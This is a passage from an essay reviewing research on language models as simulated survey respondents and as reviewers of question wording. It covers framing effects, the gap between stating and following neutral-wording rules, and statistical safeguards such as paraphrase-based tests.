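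After registering their predictions, the researchers corrected a programming error that had discarded valid simulated answers on four questions. They used the same stored answers and no data from 2026, and they published figures with and without the correction. With the predictions exactly as registered, the correlation is 0.62 for averages and 0.36 for ideology, and the correlation for employment falls to 0.43, which is not statistically significant.

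Another prediction made before the data existed gave similar results for averages. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and one on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 estimated the average answer to each item before 600 people answered them. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric items and 0.85 for the astrological ones. The astrological items were less consistent with one another even though their averages were easier to predict, so predictable answers don't prove that a question is good.

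Simulated answers to new questions are less reliable when the researcher needs percentages. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report for the polling company Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated answers were within about 2 percentage points of a real poll on President Trump's approval and on voting for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. The Baltimore rankings could still be right despite such errors, because they depend only on the questions' relative order.

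### Knowing too much

One group of errors in the Baltimore study is directly relevant to misunderstood questions. The survey listed 11 neighbourhoods and asked respondents which ones they knew nothing about. Only 4% of simulated residents knew nothing about the Homeland neighbourhood, compared with 56% of real residents. Across all 11 neighbourhoods, the predicted and real shares were negatively correlated (−0.36). Yet the simulation ranked the neighbourhoods well by how many people would seriously consider living there, with a correlation of 0.90.

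GPT-4.1 apparently kept its own knowledge of Baltimore when it played a resident who lacked it. Difficult words may cause the same problem. The British viewers who did not know what "proportion" meant exposed a faulty question, but a simulated viewer would probably understand the word and give a sensible percentage. The answers would look fine, so the question would go into the survey. Telling the model that the person left school early might help, but the model would have to imitate a specific failure to understand, which is harder than giving a less educated person's opinion.

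### What a test of wording requires

Bafna and colleagues did not test whether simulated respondents can reveal biased wording. They used only one version of each question, written by survey experts, and left comprehension problems and alternative wordings to future work.

To expose a biased wording, a simulated sample must shift between two versions of a question as people do, and it must not shift when people do not. Accurate percentages are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Suppose that a simulated percentage equals the real one plus an error, *e*. If *e*₁ is the error for the original version and *e*₂ the error for the reworded one, then

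simulated shift = real shift + (*e*₂ − *e*₁)

An error that is the same for both versions cancels out, as in the first of these invented simulations:

| | Original wording | Leading wording | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Simulation that is always 20 points too high | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Simulation that is never more than 5 points out | 45% | 45% | 0 |

The simulation with less accurate percentages would catch the leading question that the more accurate one would miss. Simulated respondents may therefore be useful for testing wording despite Pew's discouraging comparison of simulated and real percentages, but the encouraging rankings from Baltimore do not show that they are. The general point is the title of a 2026 paper, *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

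It is just as important that simulated answers don't shift between wordings that people answer alike, because a researcher can make a simulated sample as large as the budget allows. With 100,000 simulated answers to each version, the standard error of a difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so a 2-point shift would be highly significant even if it came from a quirk of the model that people don't share. Significance tests only account for chance, so researchers also need control pairs of wordings that people answer alike.

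The natural test would combine this requirement with the Baltimore design. Researchers would simulate both versions of many questions, register the predicted shifts, and then run split-ballot experiments on people. The set should include harmless rewordings as well as leading ones. The split-ballot tests by Tjuatja and colleagues were similar and had discouraging results, but they used older models without personas, and nobody asked people the reworded questions.

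### Predicting the results of experiments

More studies have tested whether models can predict the results of experiments in which people read or see something before they answer. The best-known study is by Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer. Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025) describes an early version, in which GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to 476 experimental treatments. The predicted effects correlated with the measured effects at 0.85 and were about as accurate as forecasts by human experts.

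*Nature* published the study in July 2026. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, reports that it covered 70 American survey experiments with more than 119,000 participants. GPT-4 usually predicted the direction of the effects correctly but overestimated their size by about a factor of two, as human forecasters also did. Its predictions were considerably less accurate for 15 large studies that included field experiments.

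Predictions can be exaggerated this way and still correlate highly with the real effects, because correlation ignores scale. If three treatments shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. That may be good enough for a campaign choosing the most persuasive of several messages. But a questionnaire designer has to decide whether a difference between two wordings is large enough to worry about, so a prediction that doubles the difference could lead to a needless revision.

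The treatments in such experiments are also usually more substantial than a change of wording. A typical treatment is a text, a short video or a game that might change someone's opinion or behavior. Replacing "not allow" with "forbid" gives people no new information, so a model that can predict which argument will persuade people may not be able to predict how they will react to a different verb.

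Other studies have also found that models get the direction of effects right but their size wrong. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models the same task as people in a survey experiment that asked for judgements of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 10. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size varied from model to model.

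Researchers can also ask a model to predict a result directly, without simulating respondents. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues did this in *Can large language models help predict results* (2024) for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. This was only one experiment, but it suggests that a survey designer could ask a good model which of two wordings will get more agreement.

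### Reacting too much and too little

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) comes closest to testing a change of wording. It simulates an earlier experiment on framing, or presenting an issue in a way that emphasises one aspect of it. People in that experiment rated federal spending in five areas. Some also saw a news-style passage about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, while a control group saw none. The four passages and five ratings gave 20 effects to predict.

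A passage shifted people's ratings on its subject by an average of only 0.10 standard deviations. Ratings from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, shifted by 0.64 when it used ordinary demographic personas, although its pattern of effects correlated with the human one at 0.85. Ratings from Google's Gemma 4 shifted by 0.45. A simulation that ignored every passage would probably have had a smaller average error than either model, because the human effects were so small.

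Bang and colleagues then gave the personas stable differences that did not follow from their party, such as how closely they followed politics and which issues they disagreed with their own side about. This reduced the shifts to between 0.39 and 0.48 for Qwen and to 0.31 for Gemma, which was still at least three times too large. A researcher could try to correct for the exaggeration by dividing the shifts, but the right divisor would range from about two for GPT-4 in the *Nature* study to more than six for Qwen here, so the researcher would have to measure it on people first.

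The same study retested its simulated respondents with reworded questions. The new personas answered more consistently than the others, but the study measured consistency as a correlation, so this check would not detect a rewording that raised every persona's answer by the same amount.

Models can also react too little to a change in wording. In experiments on gain–loss framing, people choose between a safe option and a gamble. They tend to choose the safe option more often when its outcome is described as lives saved than when it is described as lives lost. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models with students, who could read extra information before deciding. When students decided after reading little or none of it, the difference between the two wordings was 19 percentage points. This comparison is imperfect because each topic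 appeared with only one wording. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Ge and others in which reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, were largely insensitive to this framing.

Those models were not playing respondents, and a persona might make them react more to wording. But a null result from a simulated sample is evidence that a wording is neutral only if the same model, with the same kind of persona, has reproduced known wording effects.

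## Comparing what models say about neutral wording with how they respond to it

A model that can explain why a question should not suggest its own answer may still be swayed by a leading question such as "Don't you agree that the city should cut bus fares?" A researcher who assumes otherwise is treating four abilities as one.

- *Stating the rule* means explaining that an opening such as "don't you agree" encourages people to say yes.
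- *Spotting a breach* means flagging this draft while passing a sound question.
- *Writing by the rule* means producing something like "Do you favour or oppose lower bus fares, or do you have no opinion?"
- *Answering steadily* means giving the same answer to the draft as to the balanced version.

Textbooks can teach a model to state the rule of neutral wording, spot violations and write neutral questions, but they do much less to keep its own answers steady when a question is leading. A model answers by continuing its prompt, which includes the leading words, so they can influence the answer. People may well have the same problem, since an expert who lectures on acquiescence can still show it when filling in a questionnaire.

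No published study appears to have measured all four abilities in one model with the same set of questions. None appears even to have asked a model both to review faulty survey questions and to answer them, so any gap between the abilities has to be inferred from separate experiments.

In two experiments, naming double-barrelled wording as a fault in the prompt was not enough for the model to avoid or detect it reliably. GPT-4o still wrote double-barrelled statements, and GPT-4 missed nearly all the double-barrelled questions it reviewed. Neither experiment tested whether this wording would have changed the model's own answers.

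Claude Sonnet 4.6 has been tested more completely than the other models. In separate studies, it wrote a survey, reviewed 30 draft questions and answered reworded moral dilemmas. But each study used different material, so the results can't show whether the faults Sonnet 4.6 catches in questions would sway its own answers.

GPT-4 seems to have been poor both at noticing when draft questions encouraged socially desirable answers and at resisting such answers in personality tests, so the separate results do not even suggest a gap between what it says about neutral wording and how it responds to it.

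### Questions that mention an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mentioning one possible answer in a question makes a model more likely to choose it when the evidence stays the same. In one case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to file the claim against. Legal experts classed this as a courts problem. The models received questions that mentioned the right category ("Is this a courts question?") or a wrong one ("Is this a consumer question?"). Other versions used negation or added a premise that favoured one answer.

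The researchers built 54,756 questions this way from 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and robotics. Nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, had to answer the questions on law, finance and medicine without reasoning first.

The multiple-choice version is the more informative one, because it allows a neutral question that mentions no answer in particular. The models got 55% to 62% of the neutral questions right. The table shows what happened when the question itself mentioned an answer, for the smallest and largest model of each family:

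| Model | Right answer mentioned | Wrong answer mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 34 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6 points |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60 points |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19 points |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 36 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15 points |

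A model that always repeated the answer in the question would show a difference of 100 points, and one that ignored it would show none. The small models all showed more than a third of that maximum difference, and two of them showed 60%. The larger model did better in every family, and Llama 3.1 70B hardly reacted. Kim and colleagues also report that larger models are more consistent under misleading questions, so today's much larger models may react less strongly than Mistral 7B.

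Misleading premises had a very different effect from misleading questions. When a premise favoured a wrong answer but the question stayed neutral, accuracy was 67% to 85%, higher than on neutral questions with no premise. The premises must have helped the models in some other way, perhaps by drawing attention to the relevant facts. When the question already mentioned a wrong answer, adding a premise made little difference. Nobody has tested whether this carries over to surveys, but if it does, the wording of the question deserves more attention than a slanted introduction.

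In the yes/no format, no model correctly answered all of the roughly 63 versions of even one case. This is less bad than it sounds, because a model that made independent errors on only 5% of questions would get all 63 right just 4% of the time. The average accuracy of 52% to 61% is more troubling. Every plain question had a negated twin with the opposite correct answer, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 50%.

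An average can also hide a strong leaning towards one word. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", including models that reason before answering. It therefore scores a model by the lower of its accuracy when "yes" is right and its accuracy when "no" is right, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 0.

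Some of the errors in *Framing QA* may come from the questions. "This is not a courts question, correct?" is awkward for people too, and Kim and colleagues did not give the questions to people for comparison. A dispute with a shop that ends in a small claims court could also reasonably count as both a consumer problem and a court problem. Above all, a text determines the correct answers to these questions, whereas a model answering an opinion question has nothing to check the suggestion against. The study also measured only how models answered, and did not ask any model whether "Is this a consumer question?" was slanted wording.

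### The same trials, asked about in two ways

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, used more capable models and had them explain their answers. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions that a patient might ask, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", based on summaries of clinical trials. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions in each pair from the same summaries. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each answer concluded that the outcome with the treatment was higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

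The researchers also put the positive question to each model twice, to see how often its conclusion would change without any change of wording. Many studies of wording lack this baseline, and here it accounts for most of the result:

| | Same question twice | Positive and negative question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 76.2% agreed | 72.0% agreed | 4.2 points |
| Single questions | 75.4% agreed | 72.4% agreed | 3.0 points |
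| Conversations | 78.4% agreed | 70.7% agreed | 7.7 points |

Pairs of answers disagreed 28% of the time when the questions were worded differently and 24% of the time when they were identical. The wording had a statistically significant effect, but without the identical-question baseline it would have looked almost seven times as large.

Agreement also doesn't show which way the wording shifted the conclusions. A lower figure could mean that positive questions led to more favourable conclusions, or that the models overcorrected and became more sceptical of a treatment when the patient sounded hopeful.

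The larger effect in conversations is harder to attribute to wording. In the positive version, the patient said a friend had done well on the treatment, asked the model to confirm that it was safe, and then thanked the model for recommending it. The negative version reversed each of these. A friend's experience is weak evidence, but it is new information, and the thanks imply that the model gave advice it may never have given. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) notes that few studies have examined where implicit framing ends and explicit manipulation of the prompt begins, and these conversations fall near that boundary.

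Yun and colleagues expected the effect to be stronger with plain language than with technical language, but found no such difference. They suggest that including the same trial summaries in every prompt may have made the answers more consistent. Simulated respondents usually have only a persona to rely on, which seldom determines an answer as clearly as clinical trial results can.

### Naming a bias after the mistake

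Neither of these studies compared a model's answers with what it could say about bias. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) did, though its task was very different from a survey. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers' ages and sexes and to state their confidence. The 17-year-old had written the most formal and hedged answer, so a model that associated formality with maturity would match it to the wrong writer.

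After each attempt in most of the experiment, Lee revealed the truth and asked the model to explain its choices. The table compares accuracy when the texts came with no background with how often the later explanations contained a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping":

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
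| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, and it was by far the most likely to mention stereotypes afterwards. Lee concludes that the model that named the bias most fluently was also the most strongly influenced by it.

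The counts don't quite support that, because sessions without errors leave a model little stereotyping to acknowledge. The published accuracies imply that Claude Fable 5 made an error in only about 14 to 20 of its 96 sessions, and 18 of its explanations used the word. If most of those explanations came from sessions with errors, Fable was at least as likely as DeepSeek to acknowledge stereotyping after an error. Lee also counted only the word, and warns that it may not always refer to the model's own reasoning.

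Comparing DeepSeek with GPT-4o is fairer because the two were about equally inaccurate, yet one used the word in 60% of its explanations and the other in 2%. How well a model describes a bias in hindsight is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the bias affects it. This finding is narrower than Lee's, but it is useful to anyone who treats a model's comments on a questionnaire as a sign of how the model would answer one.

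The evidence is also limited to three short texts in English. DeepSeek wrote each explanation after Lee had revealed the answer, and its next attempt was in a new conversation, so it had no chance to apply what it had just written. A reviewer of survey questions has to recognise a fault without being told there is one.

### A gap measured inside one task

An experiment can show that a model fails to act on its own reasoning only if it records both the reasoning and the action on the same problem. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) did this with a game in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with a different unknown average payout. A good player balances pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

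A standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB) solves this by scoring each button. The score is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has seldom tried, and the player presses the button with the highest score. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 rounds.

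The model identified the button with the highest score in 87% of its written calculations. Even then, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper gives the share of these "greedy" choices as 58% in its results and 64% in its introduction, a majority in both cases. Schmied and colleagues call this mismatch between calculation and choice a knowing-doing gap.

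The result makes a similar gap in surveys more plausible, but only by analogy. Unlike an opinion question, which has no correct answer, the game has a best move that anyone can calculate. Schmied and colleagues did not vary any wording or ask the model to play a respondent. The model was a mid-sized one from 2024, and they did not test the leading models of the time.

The most effective fix in the experiment was to have the player try every button once before the model took over, which brought Gemma 2 27B almost level with the UCB method. This changed the situation in which the model acted without requiring it to understand the method any better. Further training of two smaller models on the game's rewards also narrowed the gap but did not close it.

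### Reminders, reasoning and the opposite wording

If a model can describe a bias, the simplest remedy would be to remind it of the bias before it answers. Lee tried this with one sentence telling the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. Claude Fable 5 went from 94% to 100%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the three weakest models did not improve. Lee's example of such a writer is a student addressing a teacher. If the models saw that example, the reminder nearly gave them the answer, so the weakest models' failure to improve is more informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's gain.

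Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested general remedies on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models chose between two options in moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas. The researchers then retold each dilemma with the same facts but emphasised certain values, stressed immediate or distant consequences, or made one option more vivid. On average, the retellings changed 22% to 32% of a model's decisions. Retellings that emphasised values changed 36% to 47%, compared with 18% to 22% for ordinary paraphrases. The vivid retellings changed no more decisions than paraphrases did.

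Asking the models to judge objectively or to reason before deciding made them less stable. In each of the three models, at least one of the remedies Hwang and colleagues tried for comparison raised the average share of changed decisions above 50%. The researchers interpret this as greater sensitivity to framing. But a model that picked between two options at random would also change its decision 50% of the time, so the remedies may have made the answers arbitrary. Testing the models on paraphrases with the same remedies in place would help separate these explanations.

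Their own method worked better, reducing the average to between 13% and 21%. It combines a written reminder to look past urgency, vividness and emotion with direct changes to the model's internal calculations. In one model, removing the reminder raised the share of decisions that changed with the time emphasis from 13% to 39%. A specific reminder may therefore help as part of a larger intervention, even though a general request for objectivity did not. Researchers can use this method only with models whose internal workings they can alter, which rules out most commercial ones.

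The evidence on reasoning is mixed. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than other models of similar size but showed no comparable advantage on other biases. In Huang's yes/no experiment, reasoning also reduced some effects but not others. The good results from DeepSeek-R1 don't necessarily conflict with the bad ones from the three small models, because DeepSeek-R1 was trained to reason at length, while the small models were prompted to explain themselves. A researcher cannot assume that adding "think step by step" to a survey prompt will make the answers steadier.

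Another approach is to make the model consider the opposite wording. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tested this on social stereotypes, mainly with the BBQ benchmark. A BBQ item might describe an older and a younger person who both tried to book a taxi by phone, but not how either attempt went. The negative version of the question asks who had trouble, and the positive version asks who managed easily. The right answer to both is that nobody can tell. Lim and colleagues define framing disparity as the difference between a model's bias scores on the two versions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.9 on positive questions about disability and 13.1 on negative ones, a disparity of about 12 points.

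Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing.
3. It compares the two versions and writes a short guideline for answering both fairly.
4. It revises its first answer according to the guideline.

Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this reduced the disparity on BBQ by 92% on average and the bias by 93%. Simpler prompts that told the models to be fair also reduced the disparity on BBQ, but by less. On two other tests, these prompts often reduced the average bias without reducing the disparity, and sometimes made the disparity worse.

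Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time. These are the sizes of the disparity for Llama 3.1 8B on BBQ:

| Steps used | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Guideline and revision | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Opposite wording, guideline and revision | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

For this model, the opposite wording made a clear difference on disability but added little on gender and nothing on race. Much of the benefit came simply from having the model revise its answer. The method also quadruples the number of requests to the model, which would be expensive for a large simulated sample.

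BBQ may overstate how well the method works. Lim and colleagues used only the items in which "unknown" is correct, so a model that became cautious enough to always choose "unknown" would show no bias and no disparity. In a survey, the equivalent would be a respondent who answers "don't know" to everything. Results on the two other tests also improved, but none of the three tests required the model to give an ordinary opinion.

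No one seems to have tried any of these remedies on survey questions. They also suit only some uses of a model. A model reviewing a draft question might benefit from writing out the opposite question before judging it, but a model simulating a respondent would probably lose any humanlike reactions to wording if it did the same.

### A test on paired questions

A direct test would use the same questions for every ability. It would start from pairs in which one version is neutral and the other breaks a known rule, ideally taken from unpublished split-ballot experiments, and add control pairs of neutral questions that differ only in harmless words. The procedure could be:

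1. Show the model one question at a time and ask whether the wording pushes respondents towards an answer and, if so, which one.
2. In separate conversations that do not mention survey design, ask the model to answer each version, varying the order and labels of the options.
3. Ask it to explain each rule in general terms, without showing it any of the questions.
4. Give it only the topic of each pair and ask it to write a neutral question.

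People would grade the explanations and questions without knowing where they came from. A pair would count as flagged only if the model objected to the faulty version, correctly named the direction in which it pushed answers, and accepted the neutral version. A pair would count as shifted if the answers moved in that direction by more than they did for nearly all the control pairs.

Suppose that a model explains every rule correctly and that 100 faulty pairs give these invented results:

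| | Answers shifted | Answers stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 30 pairs that the model flagged as slanted but that still shifted its answers measure the gap between what it says about wording and how it responds. Another 20 pairs shifted its answers without being flagged, which is an ordinary failure to notice the slant. In the other 10 unflagged pairs, the model gave steady answers without recognising any fault.

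If spotting a fault were unrelated to resisting it, we would expect about 70 × 50/100 = 35 flagged pairs with shifted answers, rather than the 30 observed. The answers shifted on 43% of the flagged pairs and 67% of the others, so spotting and resisting are related to some extent, though with only 100 pairs the difference would be barely statistically significant. A model whose answers shifted equally often whether or not it flagged the fault could still be an excellent reviewer, but spotting faults would not make its own answers less likely to shift.

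Even a clear difference between the rows would not prove that recognising a fault protects the answer. Blatant slants are probably easier to spot, but they may also shift answers more, which would hide some of the protection. The researchers could deal with this by having the model review the question just before answering it in a randomly chosen set of conversations. If the shift is smaller in those conversations, the review caused the difference. The direction of the shift also matters, because the model may overcorrect after a review. If support for a policy is 50% with neutral wording, 60% with leading wording, and 42% with leading wording after a review, the shift has gone from 10 points above neutral to 8 points below it.

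The researchers should also choose pairs for which the model's answers to the neutral version are divided, since near-unanimous answers can hide susceptibility, as they did in Huang's experiment. Braun cites survey researcher Jon Krosnick's estimate that acquiescence in people amounts to about 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift from an even split, the researchers would need about 390 answers to each version. That many answers are easy to collect from a model, but the researchers would have to repeat the process for every persona.

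The model would also answer the questions it wrote, in the same way as the others. If its answers to its own version of a question are close to its answers to the expert's neutral version, but its answers to the faulty version are not, the model has written a question that avoids a slant that affects its own answers. To judge the model as a simulated respondent, researchers would also need people's answers to the pairs.

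## Trials of safeguards

Reminding a model of a bias helps only if the model acts on the reminder. Researchers can also leave the model as it is and change how they question it, how they analyse its answers and what they compare those answers with. These procedures can work even if the model does not understand neutral wording, but each addresses only some kinds of error.

### Varying order and format

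A common precaution with simulated respondents is to ask each question in several forms. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that automates this. It can randomise or reverse the order of the questions and the answer options, change the option labels, remove "don't know", add or remove a middle option, introduce typing errors and paraphrase the question.

Randomising the order of the options prevents any one of them from always appearing in the position the model favours. In the group's earlier tests, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. Averaging over both orders removes this advantage, but the average may be no more meaningful than the 50/50 result from a model with no opinion.

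Random order can also be the wrong choice. If the real survey shows everyone the list in the same order, that order affects the results, as it did the General Social Survey's figures for good manners. A simulation with a random order would estimate a different figure, even if the model reacted to order exactly as people do. A researcher who wants to predict the result of a particular questionnaire should keep its order, and use other orders to check how much the simulated answers depend on it.

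The toolkit can also present a questionnaire in three ways. Kreutner and colleagues tested these with ten models, which rated 16 social groups from 0 to 100 as 7,530 participants in an American election survey. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Presentation | Requests per persona | Running time | Average error for individuals | Distance from real group distributions |
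|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each question in a new conversation | 16 | 3 h 22 min | 17.9 | 14.7 |
| One question after another in the same conversation | 16 | 9 h 29 min | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| All questions in one prompt | 1 | 1 h 35 min | 17.7 | 13.6 |

Asking all the questions at once was the fastest method and brought group distributions about 8% closer to the real ones, though it hardly improved individual predictions. Kreutner and colleagues recommend it as the default for long persona prompts, after a check on the model in question. The check matters because the smallest Gemma model did worse with this method. The method also brings back question-order effects.

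These tests show how much the answers depend on the setup, but they do not show that randomising brings the answers closer to people's. When it is easy to try many setups, it is also easier to find a striking result by chance. If a researcher compares two versions of a question in 20 independent setups and the versions do not differ, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level. Choosing the setup in advance, as the Baltimore researchers did, avoids this.

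### When harmless paraphrases create a difference

Averaging over paraphrases should make a result depend less on how one sentence is worded. But the researcher still has to decide whether a remaining difference between two versions is larger than quirks of wording alone would produce, and an ordinary significance test can be badly misleading here.

A sign test counts how many personas react more favourably to each of two sentences, and it assumes that their answers are independent. Simulated personas don't meet that assumption, because they are all the same model reading the same two sentences, and a single word that the model tends to rate favourably can tip most of them at once. Suppose 40 of 50 personas react more favourably to the first of two sentences with the same meaning. The test treats this like 40 heads in 50 tosses of a fair coin, where a split at least that uneven has a probability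 of about 1 in 40,000. The difference therefore looks certain, even though the researcher has compared only one pair of sentences.

Adding personas makes this worse. Suppose that paraphrases shift the overall result by varying amounts with a standard deviation of *t*. If each version has *m* different paraphrases, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of at least

*t*√(2/*m*)

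With *t* = 5 percentage points and *m* = 5, that is 3.2 points. The formula does not include the number of personas, so a larger simulated sample reduces the error that the sign test accounts for but not this one.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, propose a test that treats the paraphrases as the evidence. It works as follows:

1. Pair each paraphrase of version A with one of version B.
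2. For each pair, calculate the difference in the share of "yes" answers, averaged over all personas.
3. Average these differences over the pairs.
4. Reverse the signs of the differences in random combinations, and count how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

For example, six pairs might have differences of +12, +9, −4, +7, −1 and +3 points, which average +4.3. If the versions have the same effect, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, which gives 64 equally likely combinations of signs. Twelve of them have an average at least as far from zero as 4.3, so *p* = 12/64, or 19%. This is weak evidence of a difference, however many personas answered.

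To try the new test on real models, Helm and Priebe asked simulated shoppers to read messages from a customer who wanted to buy sneakers and say whether they would be interested in the product too. They split 50 paraphrases of the message into two halves and compared the halves as if they were different messages. Any significant difference was a false positive, which a sound test should produce about 5% of the time. With 50 personas, ten paraphrases and five answers to each, the sign test gave a false positive in 31% to 71% of trials, depending on the model, and the new test did so in 2% to 8%. These figures cover nine Mistral and Qwen models. A tenth model always answered "yes", so neither test could detect a difference.

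The new test also changes how a researcher should divide a fixed number of requests between paraphrases and repetitions. Repeating the same sentence cannot average out the effects of its wording, so Helm and Priebe recommend using more paraphrases instead of more repetitions. When they compared sneakers with boots, Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model showed a significant difference in 49% of trials with 5 paraphrases and 20 repetitions, and in every trial with 20 paraphrases and 5 repetitions. Part of this gain comes from the test itself. Five pairs allow only 32 combinations of signs, so an exact *p*-value cannot be below 2/32, or 6.25%. Helm and Priebe draw combinations at random, which can produce a lower value by chance. A researcher needs at least six pairs for an exact result below 5%, and preferably many more.

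The paper's formula wrongly gives paired paraphrases of A and B the same accidental shift. If they had the same shift, the shifts would cancel and the sign test would not have this problem. In the experiment, the two sets of sentences were different, so the shifts did not cancel. Survey researchers can also improve the test by using the same surrounding words for both versions, which often makes the shifts cancel at least partly. They could compare "Should the government allow..." with "Should the government forbid...", then "Do you think the government should allow..." with "Do you think the government should forbid...".

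The test still relies on someone to decide which paraphrases are equivalent. Helm and Priebe used a language model to write and check theirs, and the sneaker list included "running shoes" and "stylish sneakers", which are not quite the same product. The decision is harder in survey research because wording effects often come from changes that look harmless. Someone who had not heard of Rugg's experiment might accept "not allow" as a paraphrase of "forbid", and averaging the results would then hide the effect that a designer needs to know about.

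A significant result also does not show that people would share the preference. The experiment included no human shoppers, and preferences differed between models, with Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model leaning towards sneakers and Qwen's model of the same size towards boots. Helm and Priebe advise researchers to name the model they used and repeat the study with other models.

### Examples and repeated reviews

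Models that review draft questions need different safeguards, because they can miss faults or flag sound questions. One safeguard is few-shot prompting, which adds a few solved examples to the prompt, such as a leading question marked as faulty and a balanced one marked as sound. The sound example is important because a model shown only faulty questions may find fault with every draft.

Roberts and colleagues summarise two conference talks on using language models to evaluate survey questions. In 2024, Tao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 66 survey questions with five different prompts and compared its judgements with expert ratings. Adding recommendations for good practice and examples of both flawed and flawless questions to the prompt improved its performance. In 2026, Timbrook and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5 ten indicators of a good question and had it apply them to 100 questions,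 once with examples of problems and once without. Human coders judged the same questions. This design isolates the effect of examples in a much newer model, but Roberts and colleagues do not report the results.

Tao and colleagues also pooled repeated judgements of the same question, which made the model's flags more accurate and reduced its tendency to report too many problems. Simple arithmetic shows why this works and when it doesn't. The table assumes that a model reviews each question five times and that the runs are independent:

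| Question | Flagged in one run | Flagged in at least three of five | Flagged in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fault | 70% | 84% | over 99% |
| No fault | 30% | 16% | 83% |
| Subtle fault | 20% | 6% | 67% |

A majority vote makes the model more consistent, so it catches more of the obvious faults and raises fewer false alarms, but it also removes nearly all of the occasional correct flags for subtle faults. Rejecting a question after any single flag catches many subtle faults but also rejects most of the sound questions. No cut-off can properly separate subtly faulty questions from sound ones, because the model flags the sound ones more often.

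Pooling repeated runs would have done little for GPT-4's worst weakness in the checklist study, its failure to notice when a question implied a socially acceptable answer, because more runs would probably have produced very few flags. Using different models looks more promising. In preliminary work, Roberts and colleagues found that different models varied more than repeated runs of one model. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had different weaknesses, so each might catch faults that the other missed. The researchers did not test a combined review, which would also include both models' false alarms.

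### Expert review after the model

Most advice on using models in questionnaire design recommends a final human check. In *Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research*, Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues (2025) consider drafting and reviewing a low-risk use of language models because experts can always examine the suggestions. They think the greatest danger is false confidence among people who lack the expertise to notice bad advice.

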